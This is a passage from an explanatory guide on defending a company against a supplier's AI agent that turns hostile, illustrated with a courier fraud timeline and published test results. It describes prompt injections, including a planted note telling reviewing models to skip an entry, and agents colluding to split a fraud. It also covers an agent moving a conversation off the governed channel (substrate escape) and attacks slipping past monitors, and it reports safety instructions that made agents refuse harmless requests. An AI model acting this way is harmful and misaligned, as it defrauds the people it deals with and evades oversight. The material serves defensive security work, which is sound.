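where |X| and |W| are the numbers of messages in the sets. If an agent appears in several such sets, its highest value counts. In the example, X contains both reports and W is empty, so each agent gets 1/2. Audita then reruns the events with those messages changed, to confirm that the outcome really disappears.

Audita also checks whether each agent broke a duty written down beforehand. If the subcontractor's agent faithfully passed on a driver's false report, it helped cause the payment but broke no duty, so Audita lists it as involved but not at fault.

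Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of agents solving maths problems. They scored each method by the gap between the responsibility it assigned and the true values, so lower is better. Audita scored 0.159 without seeing the correct answers, compared with 0.589 for a language model acting as judge and 0.223 for the best rival method. In simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, the language model judges blamed an agent every time, while Audita never did. In 600 other simulations, a dishonest agent arranged events so that an innocent one became a real cause of the harm, but Audita never found the innocent agent at fault.

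The comparison favours Audita because the true values follow Audita's own definition of responsibility. Its advantage also depends on being able to rerun events. On the fixed logs of Who&When, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent in 40.8% of cases, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for judges using the same model.

The company could rerun its own agents if it has kept the exact model versions and settings, but it can't rerun the courier's. Audita is also limited to recorded messages. When the agents moved 31% of their coordination outside those messages, its results left out some of the responsibility but didn't assign any to the wrong party. A phone call between the courier firm and its subcontractor would also be missing from the record.

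### Private data in the log

A detailed log contains customers' addresses, door codes and medical orders, which makes it worth stealing, but deleting an entry breaks the chain that protects the others. Agent Flight Recorder can therefore encrypt the contents and store them outside the chain, leaving only their hashes and some basic facts in it. Each entry has its own key, so the company can let an auditor read three entries without exposing the rest.

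The company can also erase an entry's contents by destroying the key, which leaves the chain intact. Destroying only the entry's own key isn't enough in this system, because the software can derive it again from a key for the whole batch. A company that expects many deletion requests could give each entry an independent random key, but it would have to store more keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this kind of erasure always satisfies the EU's data protection law.

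A hash can also reveal a short or predictable value. Anyone who has the hash of a four-digit door code can compute the hashes of all 10,000 possible codes and find the match. The company can prevent this by adding a long random value to each entry before hashing it, as long as it encrypts that value along with the contents and deletes the two together.

### Hostile text in the log

The log also contains text that the courier's agent wrote, and the company may ask a language model to review it. In a note on a false delivery, the agent might claim that the company has already confirmed the delivery by phone and tell reviewers to skip the entry. The agent could then have a second chance to mislead the company, weeks after the company revoked the courier's access.

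Dai and colleagues' results suggest that whether a reviewing model catches an invented sentence in a log depends on what it is asked. When they asked Claude Sonnet 5 what had happened in a run, it repeated the invented sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 logs that contained one. When they asked whether the log was faithful, it flagged all 14, but also 5 of 13 faithful logs. The invented sentences only made false claims. An inserted instruction could do more damage if the reviewing model could change the log or restore the courier's access.

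Like the model that labels couriers' notes, the reviewing model should therefore have no tools and work on a copy of the log. It can return entry numbers, which ordinary code uses to fetch the original entries for a person to read. Questions with exact answers, such as which payments followed a report from this courier, don't need a model, because a search of the named fields can answer them whatever the notes contain. A hostile note might still cause the model to leave an entry out, so somebody should also read a random sample of the entries it didn't select.

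## How the defences work together

Suppose the courier firm is close to bankruptcy, and one Monday it changes its agent's instructions to get as much money and information from the company as it can. The company's staff know nothing about the change, but the company checks messages, narrows payment rights, labels its data, limits request rates, counts each courier's alarms and keeps an audit log. By the time the company claims €540 from the firm, its defences have stopped other parts of the attack.

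### One attack, from the first odd message to the review

| Time | What happens | Which defence acts | What that defence misses | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00 | The courier's agent writes in a delivery note that the finance team will now pay for waiting time without a quote | Software keeps the note away from the payment agent and opens a ticket | An employee takes the note for a misunderstanding and closes the ticket | One alarm in the courier's record |
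| Monday, 15:00 | The agent sends a €900 bill for a "pallet deposit" | The payment agent refuses the bill because it has no payment token | The agent can still bill up to €200 for any delivery it reports | A second alarm |
| Tuesday | The agent asks what rival couriers charge for a route | The labels on the rivals' prices block the reply | The agent already has last month's delivery addresses | A third alarm, so staff will now phone the customer about every delivery by this courier |
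| Wednesday and Thursday | The agent reports three deliveries that never took place and bills €180 for each | No automatic check acts, because the reports are well formed and the bills match their quotes | The company pays €540 | Three deliveries for staff to confirm by phone on Friday |
| Friday, 14:00 | The agent bills €180 for a fourth false delivery and sends five delay reports a second | The rate limit refuses most of the reports | The accepted reports still slow the guardrail, so payments wait for a person | An alarm about the burst, which goes to the employee who is phoning customers |
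| Friday, 14:20 | The agent keeps sending requests | The employee freezes the courier's access, and a fence stops the queued payment | The agent can use its access token for up to five more minutes and keeps its copies of the company's data | A list of secrets to replace and of messages and payments to check |
| The next week | The courier firm denies that its agent reported the deliveries | The signed reports in the audit log prove that it did | The log can't show why the agent lied or whether it sold the addresses | Evidence for the company's claim |

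The agent tried to collect €1,620 and got €540. The only fraud that worked was the false deliveries, which no automatic check could detect. The alarms from Monday and Tuesday helped expose that fraud. Without those alarms, the company would have phoned about only one delivery in ten, so the chance of a call about at least one of the three false deliveries would have been 27% (1 − 0.9³).

The alarms changed how many customers the staff called, but not when they called. If staff had called before each evening's payments went out, they would have found the first false delivery before paying for it, but honest couriers under suspicion would have waited longer for their money.

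The employee reasonably closed Monday's ticket, since the courier had not sent another odd message in months. The software therefore has to keep an alarm in the courier's record even after a person dismisses it.

### Combining a rate limit with a short token life

On Friday, the rate limit also made the revocation more effective. It allowed a burst of 20 requests plus 1 more each second, so the agent could make at most 320 calls during the access token's 300-second life, instead of 1,500. In Friday's attack the maximum would be about 300, because the flood had already used up the burst.

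Neither the token life nor the rate limit would be enough by itself. An agent that makes 100 calls a second could make 30,000 before its token expired if there were no rate limit. A rate limit alone would slow the agent but let it keep making calls for as long as its access lasted.

Both limits have to cover the same requests. If a second program accepts the token and keeps its own count, the worst case doubles to 640.

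Defences can also interfere with each other. If the company protects privacy by keeping only a fingerprint of an unwanted customer list sent by the courier's agent, its investigators can't read the list.

### Why miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose three filters screen messages to the payment agent, and each misses 30% of hostile ones. If they fail independently, 2.7% get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if the same messages defeat every filter, 30% get through, and two of the filters add nothing. This can happen when all three rely on similar models. The share that gets through can also be lower than 2.7% if each filter catches what the others miss.

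For two layers with miss rates p1 and p2, and a correlation ρ between their misses, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share of attacks that both layers miss:

```text
joint miss rate = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1 × (1 - p1) × p2 × (1 - p2))
```

Two filters that each miss 30% together miss 9% when ρ is 0, 19.5% when it is 0.5 and 30% when it is 1.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how far real checks depend on each other. The test used 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, including 560 that a check should block. The checks included language models acting as judges and a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in an action's text.

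| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

By the formula above, the two judges' misses had a correlation of about 0.43. Choosing a judge from another vendor made little difference. Reid and colleagues recommend a mix of models, and cite a study of more than 350 models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. Yang's results suggest that a company gains more by adding a different kind of check than by adding another vendor's model.

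The rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a set of cloud and database cases they were not written to cover. Only seven actions got past both the rules and the judge, too few to prove that the two fail independently. The test did not include an attacker who adapted to the checks, and somebody who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

The company's comparison of account numbers is harder to evade than a search for listed suspicious phrases, because it checks the payment against the company's own records.

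Handing a case to a person is a defence only if that person stops the attack. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if every handover counted as a catch, and 9.8% if none did. The ticket the employee closed on Monday would have counted as a catch under the first rule.

### Four controls on a system of six agents

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Paul and Nandy tested a set of defences together. Their system used six agents to analyse financial documents, and one agent coordinated the other five. They tried 14 kinds of prompt injection, with 50 hostile texts for each.

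Four controls were added to a system whose only protection was its agents' written instructions. Message signing attached a signature and a record of origin to each message. Sanitising checked the format and length of everything that entered or left an agent, and looked for hidden instructions. Narrow tool rights limited each agent to the tools its role required. Anomaly detection looked for unusual patterns in the traffic between agents.

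The table shows how often attacks succeeded at each entry point. In attacks on coordination, the attacker tried to make the coordinating agent misdirect work or spread a bad result.

| Controls | User input | Tool output | Messages between agents | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| With message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| With sanitising | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
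| With narrow tool rights | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| With anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| With all four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four controls cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting the table's category figures by the number of attacks in each category gives 3.2% instead of 4.2%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The conclusion is similar with either figure.

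Each control worked well against some attacks and hardly at all against others, so the combination worked better than any single control in every category. If the controls' separate reductions multiplied, 1.3% of attacks on coordination would have succeeded, but 3.4% did. In the other three categories, fewer attacks succeeded than multiplication predicts. These differences amount to only a few hostile texts in each category, so they are weak evidence about whether the controls failed independently.

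The test is weaker evidence about an agent that has turned adversarial, because Paul and Nandy's attacker controlled some of the content the agents read but not the agents themselves. They explain that signing works because an attacker can't forge a signature by injecting text, but the courier's agent has a valid key and can sign its own hostile messages. No single control other than signing brought the success rate of attacks through messages between agents below 24%.

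The attackers also didn't adapt to the four controls. The researchers revised the hostile texts to get past the agents' written instructions, then used the same texts against every defence. They acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better. Even at a 4.2% success rate, an attacker making 50 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.958^50), and the courier's agent can send 50 messages in a day. The models were from 2024, so the rates may differ for current ones.

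### What the defences cost in cooperation

A defence can make agents refuse legitimate work. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, AAAI, 2025) describes a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. The researchers sent one agent a hostile message designed to cause an explosion, and the agents often passed the instruction on in their own words.

The researchers tried two kinds of defence. One added safety instructions to every agent's prompt. The other, which they called a vaccine, gave each agent a false memory of having safely handled a hostile message. Each defence had a passive version, which told or showed the agent how to refuse, and an active version, which also had it resist the spread of the message. In a separate experiment, they measured how often agents accepted unusual but harmless requests.

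| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The safety instructions made agents much less cooperative, while the vaccines had almost no effect on cooperation. These are averages, and the effects differed greatly between models. One version of GPT-4o accepted 91.7% of harmless requests without a defence and 16.7% with active instructions. With GPT-3.5, the instructions even made explosions more common.

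These results are preliminary because the study used old models, 12 simple attacks and one imagined laboratory. Accepting an odd request is also only a rough measure of cooperation. A buying agent that refuses odd requests may be doing its job, but it will be less useful when a legitimate message is unusual, such as a driver's report that a bridge has closed.

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson et al., 2026) measured completed work instead, using newer models. In one set of tests, agents fixed software bugs while a compromised agent tried to insert a security vulnerability. A monitor that judged each action separately cut the attacker's success rate from 72% to 12%. It wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of tasks without an attack, but the agents tried again and completed about as many tasks as without the monitor. Making the monitor less strict eliminated these false alarms but raised the attacker's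 success rate to 30%.

In another defence, one model summarised outside text before the working agent used it. This reduced task completion by 9.2 percentage points because the summaries left out useful information. The attacker still succeeded in 48% of cases.

When two agents colluded, they succeeded in 30% of cases with or without the monitor, since each agent's actions could look harmless in isolation. A courier's agent and a subcontractor's agent could divide a fraud in the same way, so the company also has to check the outcome of their combined work. Like Paul and Nandy, Hagag and colleagues used fixed attacks, and they write that this probably makes the defences look better than they are.

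False alarms also add up when a message passes through many checks. Paul and Nandy's sanitising filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. At that rate, a job with 15 messages would have about a 29% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent (1 − 0.977^15). A false alarm is a minor disruption when an agent editing software can retry, but a much larger one when it holds a delivery until somebody reads the alarm.

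### Who can operate each defence

The company can use a defence only where it has control. In their framework for Australia's AI Safety Institute, Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the rules the agents share. In singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. In federated governance, several organisations run their own agents under shared rules, which a contract or platform can set. In an open environment, no central authority governs the agents, though some participants may follow voluntary standards.

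The table applies these settings to the defences in the courier example.

| Defence | One organisation runs every agent | Several organisations share rules | No one governs the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message checks | The company sets the format and meaning for all its agents | The company checks what it receives, and the contract defines the fields | The company checks what it receives and assumes nothing about its meaning |
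| Narrow rights | The company issues and checks every right | Each firm limits the rights it grants, and the contract can restrict subcontractors | The company gives unknown agents few rights or none |
| Limits on information | The company can follow data from agent to agent | The company controls what it sends, and the contract limits further use | The company sends only what it can afford to see published |
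| Rate limits | The company limits each agent and the whole system | The company limits its own intake, and a platform can limit a firm across all its customers | The company limits its own intake, but an attacker can return under another name |
| Noticing a turned agent | The company can inspect the agent's memory and actions | The company uses its own records, and a platform can compare many firms | The company checks each request, because it may have no reliable history |
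| Cutting an agent off | The company can stop the agent itself | The company withdraws what it granted, and a platform can suspend the agent | The company can only stop dealing with the agent |
| Reconstructing events | The company has every agent's log | Both firms keep signed receipts, and the contract can require them to share logs | The company has its own log and whatever the other side chose to sign |

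The buying agent and the payment agent fall under singular governance. The courier's agent falls under federated governance only if the contract covers its conduct. If the contract was written for human dispatchers, the company has little more control over the courier's agent than it would in an open environment, even if it knows the courier well.

If a company builds a system to deal with a supplier's staff and the supplier then starts using an agent, the system gains an agent the company doesn't control. Reid and colleagues warn that the company may overlook this change. They suggest that organisations agree on the meaning of key terms, test their agents together, and set rules for disputes and for cancelling large commitments. If a small customer can't persuade a large courier to accept these measures, it should treat the courier's agent with more caution.

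The other agent can also try to move a conversation out of the governed setting. For example, the courier's agent might ask the buying agent to continue on a different chat service, where the company keeps no log and sets no limits. Reid and colleagues call this substrate escape. They cite a demonstration by Zenity Labs in which a prompt injection made an agent set up a new link to Telegram and take messages from an attacker's bot. The company can prevent this by letting the buying agent connect only to approved addresses.

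Reid and colleagues list a purchasing agent that negotiates with a supplier's agent as a federated case. Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but the suppliers' negotiators are still people. The courier example therefore describes a likely next step, not common practice.

### An order of adoption for a small team

A small team can't build every defence at once. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes how the company's own security testers attacked several agents over six months. Agents were typically vulnerable because too many people could use them, or because they could run arbitrary programs, connect to any outside address, or read passwords and keys. The testers often got past safety instructions and model judges just by claiming to be administrators or to be fixing a fault. NVIDIA therefore recommends starting with controls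 that a model's output can't change.

For a company like the one in the example, a sensible order is:

1. Put payments behind ordinary code. The code compares each bill with the quote and the account on file, and a person approves anything else. This protects the money directly, even if a hostile message has fooled every model in the system.

2. Phone a random sample of customers before paying for their deliveries. This needs no new software, and it is the only defence in the example that detects a well-formed lie.

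3. Reduce what the agents can reach and send. The team should remove tools that run commands, keep passwords and keys away from the agents, issue short-lived tokens, block connections to unapproved addresses and send couriers only the fields they need. These measures work best together. When NVIDIA's testers couldn't send stolen keys over the network, they persuaded agents to reveal them in the chat.

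4. Keep a log that the agents can't change, and send its latest hash to an outside accountant every evening. The team can add a better filter after an attack, but it can't go back and record messages that it never logged.

5. Set limits on requests and spending, and give everyone on duty the power to freeze a supplier. The team should practise the freeze. It can also slip a few false bills of its own into the approval queue to see whether staff notice them, a test that Reid and colleagues recommend for human reviewers.

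6. Add model-based filters, monitors and trust scores. They can catch attacks that the team didn't foresee, but they need tuning, and their false alarms take up staff time. By this stage, the earlier steps limit the damage when a model makes a mistake.

Chu's proposed minimum set of defences overlaps with this list but adds message signing and memory controls. The team can use the signatures that A2A supports for Agent Cards, and add signed delivery reports when it next renews the courier's contract. If the buying agent keeps notes between deliveries, the software should record the source of each note from the start.

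The team can leave shared revocation systems and tokens for long delegation chains until later. With a single courier, these defences would add work without stopping any part of the attack described above.
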